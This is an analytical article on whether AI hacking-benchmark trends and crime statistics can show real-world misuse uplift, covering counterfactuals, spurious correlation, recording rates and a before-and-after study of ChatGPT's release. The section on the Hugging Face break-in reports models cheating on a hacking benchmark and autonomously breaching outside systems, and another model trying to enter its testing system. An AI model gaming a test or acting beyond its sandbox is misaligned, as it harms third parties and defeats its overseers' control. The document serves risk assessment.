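# Inferring real-world misuse uplift from AI benchmark trends and crime statistics

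## What uplift means and what it would take to show it

In research on AI misuse, uplift is how much access to AI changes an outcome compared with what would have happened without it. The outcome can be as small as whether a student finishes a hacking exercise, or as large as the money fraudsters take from a country in a year. Interest in uplift has grown because AI systems are scoring higher on hacking tests while authorities are receiving more reports of cybercrime, which raises the question of how much of the crime is due to AI.

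The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range built to resemble a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published that December, describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title broke into it in every run that finished, but a third, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed each time.

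The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. Complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Reported losses rose 26% to $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that attackers use AI and that it contributes to faster and larger attacks. But they write that its exact impact on the frequency of attacks "remains unknown", partly because better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks.

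### Definition

Uplift is a subtraction:

Uplift = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

Y is the outcome of interest, such as money stolen or systems breached. Both terms refer to the same offender over the same period, and only access to AI differs.

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails and takes $50,000 from a company. If the fraudster would have written clumsier emails without it and taken $30,000, the uplift is $20,000. If an old template would have worked just as well, the uplift is zero, even though AI wrote every word. If the fraudster would never have tried without the chatbot, the uplift is the full $50,000. Investigators may be able to establish that the fraudster took $50,000 and used a chatbot, but they cannot observe how much the fraudster would have taken without it, because the attack happened only once. This unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual, and every method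 of measuring uplift has to estimate it.

Statisticians call this the potential outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply it to "human uplift studies", which test how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. They call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Uplift can also be negative. For example, an offender who switches from a quiet manual method to a noisy automated one might get caught more often.

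"Without AI" also needs a definition. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. A company deciding whether to release a new model makes a narrower comparison, between a world with that model and a world with only the tools already available. The same model could show large uplift against the first baseline and almost none against the second, so an uplift figure is hard to interpret without its baseline.

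Task uplift is the improvement AI gives people on a set task under test conditions. If 30% of participants complete a hacking exercise without AI and 40% complete it with AI, the task uplift is 10 percentage points. Real-world uplift is the change in actual attacks or harm across society caused by offenders' access to AI. A task uplift of 10 points does not imply a 10% rise in crime, or any other particular figure. The participants may be very different from offenders, and the exercise may cover a part of the job that was not holding offenders back. The effect on crime can also be larger than the test result suggests, since one gang that automates a modest improvement can apply it to thousands of victims.

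### New offenders and busier offenders

AI can add to crime by enabling new people to attack, or by letting existing offenders attack faster and more often. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call these capability uplift and throughput uplift. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and tested a Gemini model that solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. They concluded that AI at the time mostly added speed and scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* divides uplift differently, into a higher chance of success, more attacks, and larger or better-defended victims.

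Models have improved enormously since then, but a recent official account of real attacks is similar. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out hacking tasks autonomously. It worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but in the NCSC's view it gave the typical attacker "no new capability". The agency also said these tools gave "an uplift in capability", so "uplift" does not always have the strict meaning used here. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but leave their goals mostly unchanged.

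A count of attacks cannot distinguish the two kinds of uplift, because a thousand extra attacks could come from ten established groups making a hundred more each or from a thousand newcomers making one each. Telling them apart requires knowing who the offenders are and what they could do before. Bengio and colleagues see some sign of both. They judge that AI has played a limited part in the growth of data theft, but think some of the people involved would be unlikely to attack without AI.

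### From capability to recorded crime

Eight steps lie between a test score and a crime figure: capability, access, adoption, attempts, success against defences, harm, detection and reporting. The example of an imaginary gang that sends fake invoices to small firms illustrates each step. The gang is phishing, which means posing as a trusted sender to obtain a payment or a password.

Uplift first requires that some model can write a convincing invoice email, in the right language and with the right details about the firm. Benchmarks test this kind of capability.

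The gang then needs access to such a model. A public chatbot may refuse the request. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so its results do not describe the versions that ordinary customers use. There are ways around a refusal. The NCSC mentions cheap and capable open models, which anyone can download and run, and illegal resellers of access to closed models.

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that cybercriminals innovate when their profits fall, and seldom just because a new technology has appeared. The gang may therefore not adopt the chatbot if its old template still brings in money. This argument is based on the history of ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, and it may hold less well for tools that cost almost nothing to try.

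If the gang does adopt AI, it may make more attempts, but only until it runs short of something else, such as email addresses or bank accounts to receive the money. RUSI describes a real ransomware case in which the Cl0p group used a single flaw in the file-transfer product MOVEit to take data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. There were indications that the group struggled to manage so many victims, a problem that better tools for breaking in would not have solved.

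The emails then have to get past spam filters, wary staff and the bank's own checks. Benchmarks often leave out these defences. Zero Energy, for example, had no security team watching the network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) relays AISI's caution that the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

The firm is harmed if an employee pays, and the size of the loss depends on the amount invoiced and whether the bank can recover the money. Somebody at the firm then has to notice the fraud, which may take months, and the firm has to report it. Many firms do not, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that the number of victims who never come forward is unknown. If the firm files a complaint and IC3 classes it as phishing, it is counted in the phishing and spoofing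 total, which was 191,561 complaints for 2025.

The benchmark measures the first step and the crime statistic measures the last, and much can happen in between. As a hypothetical example, suppose the gang sends 10,000 emails a month, 1% of them lead to a payment, and 10% of the victims notice and report it. This 10% is the recording rate, the share of real incidents that enter the count.

| What changes | Emails | Share that succeed | Recording rate | Victims | Complaints |
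|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| AI doubles the emails | 20,000 | 1% | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Banks make reporting easier | 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| AI doubles the emails, filters improve | 20,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 100 | 10 |

Complaints double in the second row because of AI and in the third for a reason unrelated to AI. In the last row, AI has an effect that isn't visible in the total. With the better filters and no AI, there would have been 50 victims and 5 complaints.

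The steps also take time. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates for months by September 2026, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. The NCSC reported a marked rise two months later. Someone comparing capability and crime in September could have concluded that the connection was weak, although crime may only have lagged behind capability.

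### Statistical terms

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them over time. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, and it depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. Scores are too high if the training data included the answers, and too low if testers fail to draw out what the model can do.

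Incident statistics are counts of attacks, complaints or losses gathered by police forces, security companies, reporting sites or surveys. An effect of AI on complaints could be invisible in losses, and vice versa, because different crimes can dominate each. Phishing and spoofing produced the most complaints to IC3 in 2025, while investment fraud, with 72,984 complaints, was the main source of fraud losses.

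A confounder affects both AI access or capability and the incident count, which creates a misleading link between them. Criminal skill is a likely confounder. For example, gangs using AI might steal $100,000 a month on average while gangs without it steal $60,000. If the more skilled gangs adopted AI first, they might have stolen $90,000 without it. The uplift would then be only $10,000 of the $40,000 gap, and the other $30,000 would reflect skill. Comparisons over time have confounders too. As more commerce moves online, people use more AI and criminals find more targets, so AI use and crime would rise together even if no criminal used AI.

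Randomisation deals with this problem by letting chance decide who gets AI. On average, skilled and unskilled people then fall evenly between the groups with and without AI, as do people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. The group without AI stands in for the missing counterfactual, and the difference between the group averages estimates the average uplift. Researchers can do this with volunteers and set tasks, as in later trials of AI help with hacking and phishing. They cannot randomly assign AI to the world's criminals or rerun 2025 without it, so estimates of real-world uplift have to rest on weaker comparisons or on models that quantify each step.

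Even a randomised comparison is subject to chance, and a confidence interval expresses how much. Suppose 20 of 50 people complete an exercise with AI, and 15 of 50 complete it without. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +29, so AI might have helped a great deal or hindered slightly. The "95%" means that over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between about 6 and 14 points, which makes it hard to believe that AI had no effect. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants, so wide intervals are to be expected. These intervals account only for chance, and not for participants who are unlike criminals or for a change in the recording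 rate.

### Why the answer matters

Developers of advanced AI publish safety frameworks that describe when a model becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions, and some frameworks define that point by uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one that sets two thresholds at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. One threshold covers helping non-experts make and use weapons of mass destruction, and the other covers helping moderately skilled hackers find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The framework proposes controlled trials to measure the uplift but doesn't specify how much would be material, so a result of 10 points could support either releasing the model or holding it back. Governments also have a stake in measuring uplift. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations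 of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require companies to report safety evaluations publicly.

The value of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests for malicious code, depends on where offenders get help. If newcomers rely on a public chatbot, a refusal may prevent an attack. If established gangs run open models on their own computers, stricter refusals by the chatbot prevent little crime. Bengio and colleagues also warn that blocking cyber-related requests can hamper defenders.

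For defence spending, the kind of uplift matters as much as the amount. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot choose which protection to buy from a high score on one hacking skill alone. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment in resilience because AI is uncovering and exploiting long-standing weaknesses. That fits throughput uplift, which calls for familiar defences. The agency said in November that good basic security could prevent nearly everything it had seen. With capability uplift, small organisations that skilled attackers had never bothered with would start to need much stronger protection. If much of the rise in complaints came from better reporting, the losses would still be real, but they would be a poor guide to how much to spend against AI in particular.

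## Comparing benchmark trends with incident trends

The most direct way to look for uplift in public data is to plot AI test scores and recorded attacks over the same years. Both go up, but that alone doesn't show that one drives the other. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), for example, cites 149 documented AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety.

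### The benchmark trend

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time without help. The length of each task in the test set is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need to finish it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

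Other groups also find rapid growth. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering. The research firm Lyptus puts the doubling time for hacking at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

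The exact rate is uncertain because it depends on few models and few long tasks. Leaving out any one model changes AISI's estimate of 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest task, a problem known as saturation. AISI delays saturation by capping the amount of text a model can process per task. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

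Saturation has already made some older general tests useless for comparing the best models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found that leading developers no longer report scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scores 98.6 on MATH-500 but 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test on which Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7. MATH-500 scores would level off near 100 while AI kept improving, so their correlation with crime would weaken even if AI's effect on crime were growing.

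Researchers respond by building harder tests, but scores on a new test are not on the same scale as scores on the old one. For example, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI's simulated network Zero Energy took five months to build, and that AISI expected it to stay unsolved for much longer than it did. The median cost of breaking in was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than the network that Mythos Preview broke into in April. The two results show progress, but nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from them.

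Scores can also rise without a matching gain in ability as more test answers end up in training data, a problem known as contamination. But tests can understate ability too. Bengio and colleagues mention cases in which outsiders added software that helps a model plan and use tools, and got more hacking ability out of it than its pre-release tests had shown.

Most of the targets are also passive. AISI's earlier simulated networks had no defences, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 adds that a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI still regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do. Even so, higher scores on such tests do not show how quickly the chance of breaking into a well-defended company is rising.

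### Why rising series correlate

No published study appears to have tested statistically whether incident counts follow benchmark scores. The closest is *Unintentional Consequences* (2025), which looks for a change in reports of malicious internet addresses after the release of ChatGPT but does not use benchmark scores. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) converts benchmark scores into risk estimates, but it uses experts' judgement rather than incident data to do so.

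The missing study would be easy to run and would almost certainly find a strong correlation. The invented numbers below show how scores on a hacking benchmark and a country's fraud complaints might change over time.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 10 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 80 |
| Complaints (thousands) | 100 | 112 | 118 | 131 | 139 |

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect upward straight-line relationship. It is 0.98 between AI benchmark scores and fraud complaints, but 0.995 between the year number and fraud complaints. An unrelated quantity that rose steadily over the same years might correlate with complaints just as well as the benchmark scores do.

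The formula for the coefficient explains why:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the score in a given year, y is the number of complaints, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the five years. When both series rise, their early values are below average and their late values are above it. The formula therefore multiplies two negative numbers for early years and two positive numbers for late years. Almost every product is positive, so r is close to 1 whether or not the two series are related.

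The British statistician George Udny Yule described such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. One of his examples was a correlation of 0.95 between England's death rate and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that the problem, which they called spurious regression, can occur without a steady trend. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, and regressed one on the other. A standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in about three quarters of cases.

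Passing time also creates correlations between AI benchmarks. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares 15 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.68 even between those in different categories. It cautions that benchmarks covering many years correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

More frequent data helps less than one might expect. Four years of monthly figures give 48 observations, but each month resembles the one before. A common approximation for the number of independent observations behind a correlation is

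n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

where n is the number of months, and a and b are the correlations of each series with its own value a month earlier. If a and b are both 0.9, the 48 months are worth about 5 independent ones.

The benchmark trend also changes only when a notable model comes out, a few times a year. Adding more countries does not solve this. Data from 50 countries over 48 months would give 2,400 monthly observations, but offenders in all of them would have gained access to much the same models at much the same time. Anything else that happened worldwide around a release would look like an effect of the model.

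### Differencing, lags and controls

The usual remedy for a shared trend is differencing, or comparing changes instead of levels. In the invented example, the score rises by 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, while complaints rise by 12,000, 6,000, 13,000 and 8,000. The correlation between these changes is −0.2. This shows that the 0.98 correlation came from the shared trend, but four pairs of numbers are too few for the negative correlation to be evidence that AI reduces fraud.

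Differencing has a drawback for AI data. If the time horizon doubled exactly every 4.7 months, it would grow by the same 16% every month, and a constant growth rate cannot explain why complaints rise more in some months than in others. The analysis would then depend entirely on departures from the trend, such as the jump with Mythos Preview. These are few, and AISI's measurements of the largest are the least precise because the models are close to the limit of its tests.

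Gradual effects are also easy to miss. If AI raised fraud by 24% over two years as more offenders took it up, the increase would be about 1% a month, which would go unnoticed in a series that normally swings by 10% from month to month. Tests for cointegration, which check whether two drifting series have a stable long-run relationship, are better suited to slow effects but need much longer records than yet exist for AI.

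An analyst can also compare this month's incidents with scores from several months earlier, since offenders need time to get a model and learn to use it. AISI's tests give some idea of how long this lag should be. The best open model it had tested by mid-2026, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. So the right lag has been changing, and it would be different for criminals who buy illegal access to closed models.

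Analysts who don't know the right lag between benchmark and incident trends may test every lag from 0 to 12 months. If those 13 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 49%. Analysts can avoid this by committing to one lag before they look at the data.

Controls are variables that an analyst adds to a regression to separate their influence from AI's. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies this approach to the AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit cases. It corrects for the delay between an incident and its report, and uses Google search data to distinguish a real change in risk from a surge in public attention.

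Adding controls can help, but a control can also remove part of the effect being measured. A serious AI-assisted attack makes people search for news about it, so adjusting for searches may subtract some of the real increase. With the equivalent of five independent observations, a regression with half a dozen controls could also fit the data almost perfectly without giving a reliable estimate of AI's effect.

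### What else moves the counts

In a short series, anything that changes over the same years can mislead like a confounder, even if it is unrelated to AI.

Cryptocurrency prices mainly affect losses. A thief who takes 100 coins worth $30,000 each causes a loss of $3 million. If the price doubles, the same theft counts as a loss of $6 million. Rising prices also attract inexperienced investors, who are easier to deceive with fake investment schemes.

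Police takedowns temporarily lower the number of attacks. If officers break up a large gang in January and its members regroup by the summer, attacks will rise steeply over those months. An analyst who starts the chart in January might attribute the rise to AI models released that spring.

Decisions by private companies can have a similar effect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) gives the example of Freenom, which offered free domain names. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the end of Freenom's free service. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, so a naive analyst could have concluded that chatbots reduce phishing.

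War can raise or lower incident counts. Governments and volunteers attack the other side's networks, but fighting can also split criminal groups that had members in both countries. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months before ChatGPT's release, so 2022 is an awkward baseline for judging the effects of AI.

Growth in software and online payments creates more flaws to exploit and more opportunities for fraud. If payments grow by 10% and the fraudulent share stays the same, fraud also grows by 10%. Dividing fraud by the number of payments would correct for this. But AI is also partly why there is more software. If companies use AI to write code faster and some of it is insecure, criminals may break into more systems without using AI themselves. AI would have contributed to those attacks, but they would not count as uplift.

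Improving defences usually lower incident counts, which can hide uplift. If a bank gets better at stopping suspicious transfers, fraud may stay flat even as attackers become more productive. Because defenders use AI too, their defences may also improve as benchmark scores rise. Regressing incidents on those scores would then estimate the net effect of AI on both sides, which is useful to know but different from what offenders gain.

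Public attention to AI affects which incidents get into the data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the AI Incident Database depends on volunteers and the media, so more interest in AI produces more reports and a spurious correlation between reports and AI use. But it adds that journalists may stop covering individual incidents as AI becomes routine, and suggests that this underreporting is probably the larger problem.

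*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that an incident enters such a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part and reports it, and the report is then picked up and judged relevant. Dramatic cases with English-speaking victims are more likely to be recorded. The rise from 149 to 362 incidents could therefore reflect more harm, more interest in AI or both. These incidents also include many kinds of AI failure, not just crime.

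### When the recording rate changes

The count also depends on the recording rate, which can create a trend or hide one.

Suppose a country has 1,000 real cases of online fraud a year and authorities record 200 of them, or 20%. The government then opens a simple reporting website, newspapers run stories about AI scams, and the recording rate rises to 40%. The next year there are again 1,000 real cases, but authorities record 400. Recorded fraud has doubled in a year when AI also improved, but actual fraud has not increased.

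In another country, real cases rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while the recording rate falls from 30% to 20%, so the recorded count is 300 in both years. The rate might fall because fraudsters have switched to smaller sums that victims don't bother to report, or because the messages are so convincing that fewer victims realise what happened. An analyst who saw only the recorded count might conclude that AI had made no difference, although there were 500 more real cases, which AI may or may not have caused.

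AI may change the recording rate. More convincing fraud could lower it, and better detection software could raise it. The error would then be correlated with AI capability, so more years of data would not average it out.

An independent estimate of the recording rate would help, even a rough one. It could come from a survey that asks a random sample of people about fraud they did not report. If the count is 400 and the rate is between 20% and 40%, there were between 1,000 and 2,000 real cases. With a range this wide, a 30% rise in the count would be hard to interpret unless there was good reason to think the rate had stayed the same.

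### From capability to use

Even a perfect benchmark and a complete count of crimes would not show whether offenders had used the ability the benchmark measured. Lukošiūtė and Swanda object to studies that treat success on a hacking test as direct evidence of risk. They argue that a risk assessment has to establish what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how much damage it would do. A benchmark identifies a possible danger and gives a partial idea of how often it might occur.

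How often offenders use a tool also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more people at once, is easy for beginners and gets past existing defences. AI-written phishing emails seem to do well on all of these, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. One of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's explanations is that writing emails was never the main obstacle. Phishing fell after Freenom stopped offering free web addresses, which suggests that cheap addresses mattered more.

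Benchmarks may also test the wrong skill. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. For these scammers, a model that writes more persuasive emails could be counterproductive.

The criticism of benchmarks is persuasive, but the flat phishing figures are weaker support for it. They come from a comparison of trends, and attacks can rise while the number of complaints stays stable. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI. Since their paper appeared in early 2025, British officials have reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks.

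Bengio and colleagues combine the trends with other evidence. They judge it very likely that AI contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfake fraud, because AI can clearly do the work and several sources describe criminals using it. They think AI also contributed to the development of malicious software, but that other factors mattered more. These are expert judgements and do not include an estimate of how many attacks AI added. Most of the evidence comes from incident reports and security companies, which the review says "rarely allow for confident attribution" because a trend may have causes unrelated to AI.

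### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 shows what benchmarks can predict. OpenAI reported that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. The models acted without human direction and used at least three previously unknown security flaws, some in OpenAI's own systems.

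Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out the hack should not have been a surprise. In several independent tests, leading models had already found unknown flaws in real software and combined them to take over realistic systems. In one such test, GPT-5.6 Sol discovered new flaws in widely used programs and mobile devices. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the testing system.

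Incident data would have given much less warning than the benchmarks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete real-world attack on its own. A forecast based on past incidents would therefore have predicted no such attacks, even though the benchmarks showed that one was possible.

The test results did not show when the break-in would happen, who the victim would be or how many more would follow. Epoch AI concedes that the details would have been hard to predict, and it published its analysis the day after OpenAI's announcement, when it was already clear which test results mattered. The break-in also doesn't show how often criminals use AI, because no criminal was involved and OpenAI's models were running with their safeguards disabled.

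A failed test can be misleading too. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a successful attack on a real company, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy later in the year. It had a stronger partner in the attack, and AISI thinks it might have solved Zero Energy with more time or better prompting. Success on a benchmark shows that a model can do something under the test conditions, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't do it elsewhere.

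Epoch AI thought the most capable models had probably helped cybersecurity more than they had harmed it so far, because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. It cited a large increase in serious software flaws that people had disclosed and fixed. This increase closely matched the rise in benchmark scores, but it is weak evidence of growing danger because defenders were probably responsible for much of it. Epoch AI expected many more attacks as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face if equally capable models became widely available.

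### What trend comparison can do

Trend comparison is most useful as an early warning. Benchmark results are usually available within weeks of a model's release, and sometimes before it, while annual crime figures can take more than a year to reflect a change. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, hacking ability similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's could be available to anyone between March and June 2027. That forecast is rough because Epoch AI doubts that the usual gap applies after the sudden jumps of 2026. Organisations can still start to prepare without knowing the exact month.

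Officials already use benchmarks in this way. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared in December, alongside the Zero Energy results, and warns that AI's progress has changed the risks for every organisation. Such a warning doesn't require proof that AI has already increased crime, because security updates and backups are worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong, and waiting for the crime figures would use up the time available to prepare.

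Some warnings based on capability turn out to be false alarms. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an AI system misidentifies them. Researchers have studied them since 2013 and have shown that they could, in principle, fool self-driving cars. More than a decade later, Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the technique to cause harm. Comparing capability with incidents can show when a predicted threat has failed to appear.

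The comparison can also rule out extreme claims. If cybercrime had grown in proportion to the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete, it would have increased 5.9-fold in 2025, and complaints to the FBI's centre would have reached about 5 million, five times the actual figure. Cybercrime could have grown that much only if the recording rate had fallen by 80% in a single year. That is hard to believe, so cybercrime almost certainly grew more slowly than the length of hacking tasks AI can complete.

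With stronger assumptions, the same figures give an upper limit. If the recording rate stayed the same, and complaints would not have fallen had AI's contribution stayed at its 2024 level, then AI's contribution grew by at most 149,000 complaints, the whole increase from 2024 to 2025. The limit is sensitive to these assumptions. For example, if better defences would otherwise have reduced complaints by 10%, it rises to 235,000.

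## Before-and-after studies of AI releases

Before-and-after studies look for an abrupt change in crime just after an AI system's release date. Benchmark scores and crime both drift upwards over years, but that shared trend cannot explain such a sudden change.

The simplest before-and-after study compares one figure from before a release with one from after it. The security company SlashNext did this when it reported a 1,265% rise in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. A rise measured this way includes any growth that was already under way. An interrupted time series accounts for earlier growth by fitting a trend to the period before the release, extending it forward, and testing whether the level or slope changes after the release.

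Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (also titled *Unintentional Consequences*), applied this method to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To their knowledge, theirs is the first study to test statistically whether malicious activity rose after generative AI reached the public.

### The equation

The study fits this equation to weekly counts of reports:

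Y = β₀ + β₁ × Time + β₂ × Intervention + β₃ × Time after intervention + ε

Y is the number of reports in a given week, and Time is the number of weeks since the data began. Intervention is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. Time after intervention is 0 before the release and the number of weeks since the release afterwards. The error term, ε, is the variation in Y that the other terms don't explain.

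Each β is a number that the analyst estimates from the data:

- β₀ is the level at the start of the series.
- β₁ is the weekly trend before the release.
- β₂ is the jump at the release.
- β₃ is the change in the weekly trend after the release, so the new trend is β₁ + β₃.

The counterfactual is the pre-release trend extended past the release, β₀ + β₁ × Time. The estimated effect n weeks after the release is therefore β₂ + β₃ × n. This is the effect of ChatGPT only if nothing else made the count depart from its earlier trend.

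### Two sets of reports

Luu and Samuel used data from two websites. On AbuseIPDB, server operators report the IP addresses of machines that attack their servers. The site publishes only the latest 30 days of data, so Luu and Samuel assembled a longer series from copies in the Internet Archive, with 464,190,074 reported addresses. On Chainabuse, members of the public report cryptocurrency scams, and that dataset has 281,115 reports.

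| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 a week | 529 a week |
| Trend before release (β₁) | +14,110 a week (p = 0.057) | +4.2 a week (p = 0.005) |
| Jump at release (β₂) | +1,120,000 (p < 0.001) | +722 (p < 0.001) |
| 95% confidence interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 416 to 1,028 |
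| Change in trend (β₃) | −16,670 a week (p = 0.079) | +10.2 a week (p = 0.044) |

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Both jumps have p-values far below 0.05, but the change in AbuseIPDB's trend is not statistically significant.

The AbuseIPDB data start about 48 weeks before the release. By the release, the old trend had reached about 4.6 million reports a week (3,931,000 + 48 × 14,110), so the jump of 1.12 million was an increase of about 24%.

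The effect then shrinks by 16,670 every week. After 48 weeks, when the data end, it is 1,120,000 − 48 × 16,670, or about 320,000 reports a week, which puts reports 6% above the old trend. If the decline continued at the same rate, the effect would reach zero after about 67 weeks, in March 2024.

The jump of 1.12 million happens once, but the weekly decline of 16,670 accumulates, and by the end of the study it has cancelled more than 70% of the jump. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial because they compare the two figures directly. The decline is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a weekly fall of 35,300 to a weekly rise of about 2,000. The largest fall would erase the jump within 32 weeks, while a rise would slowly add to it. These data are not enough to establish whether the increase that followed ChatGPT's release was lasting or temporary.

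In the Chainabuse estimates, by contrast, weekly reports jumped by 722 at the release, about 76% above the roughly 950 expected from the old trend. The effect then grew by about 10 weekly reports each week and was close to 1,200 by October 2023, roughly doubling the number of reports.

The Chainabuse figures are inconsistent. Fitting an equation like this one by the usual method gives weekly values that add up to the actual total, but the published coefficients imply about 163,000 reports over the 145 weeks, 118,000 fewer than the stated total. Luu and Samuel do not explain the difference. The stated total may include reports from before 2021. The same check on AbuseIPDB comes within a few per cent of its stated total.

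### Whether offenders could have reacted so quickly

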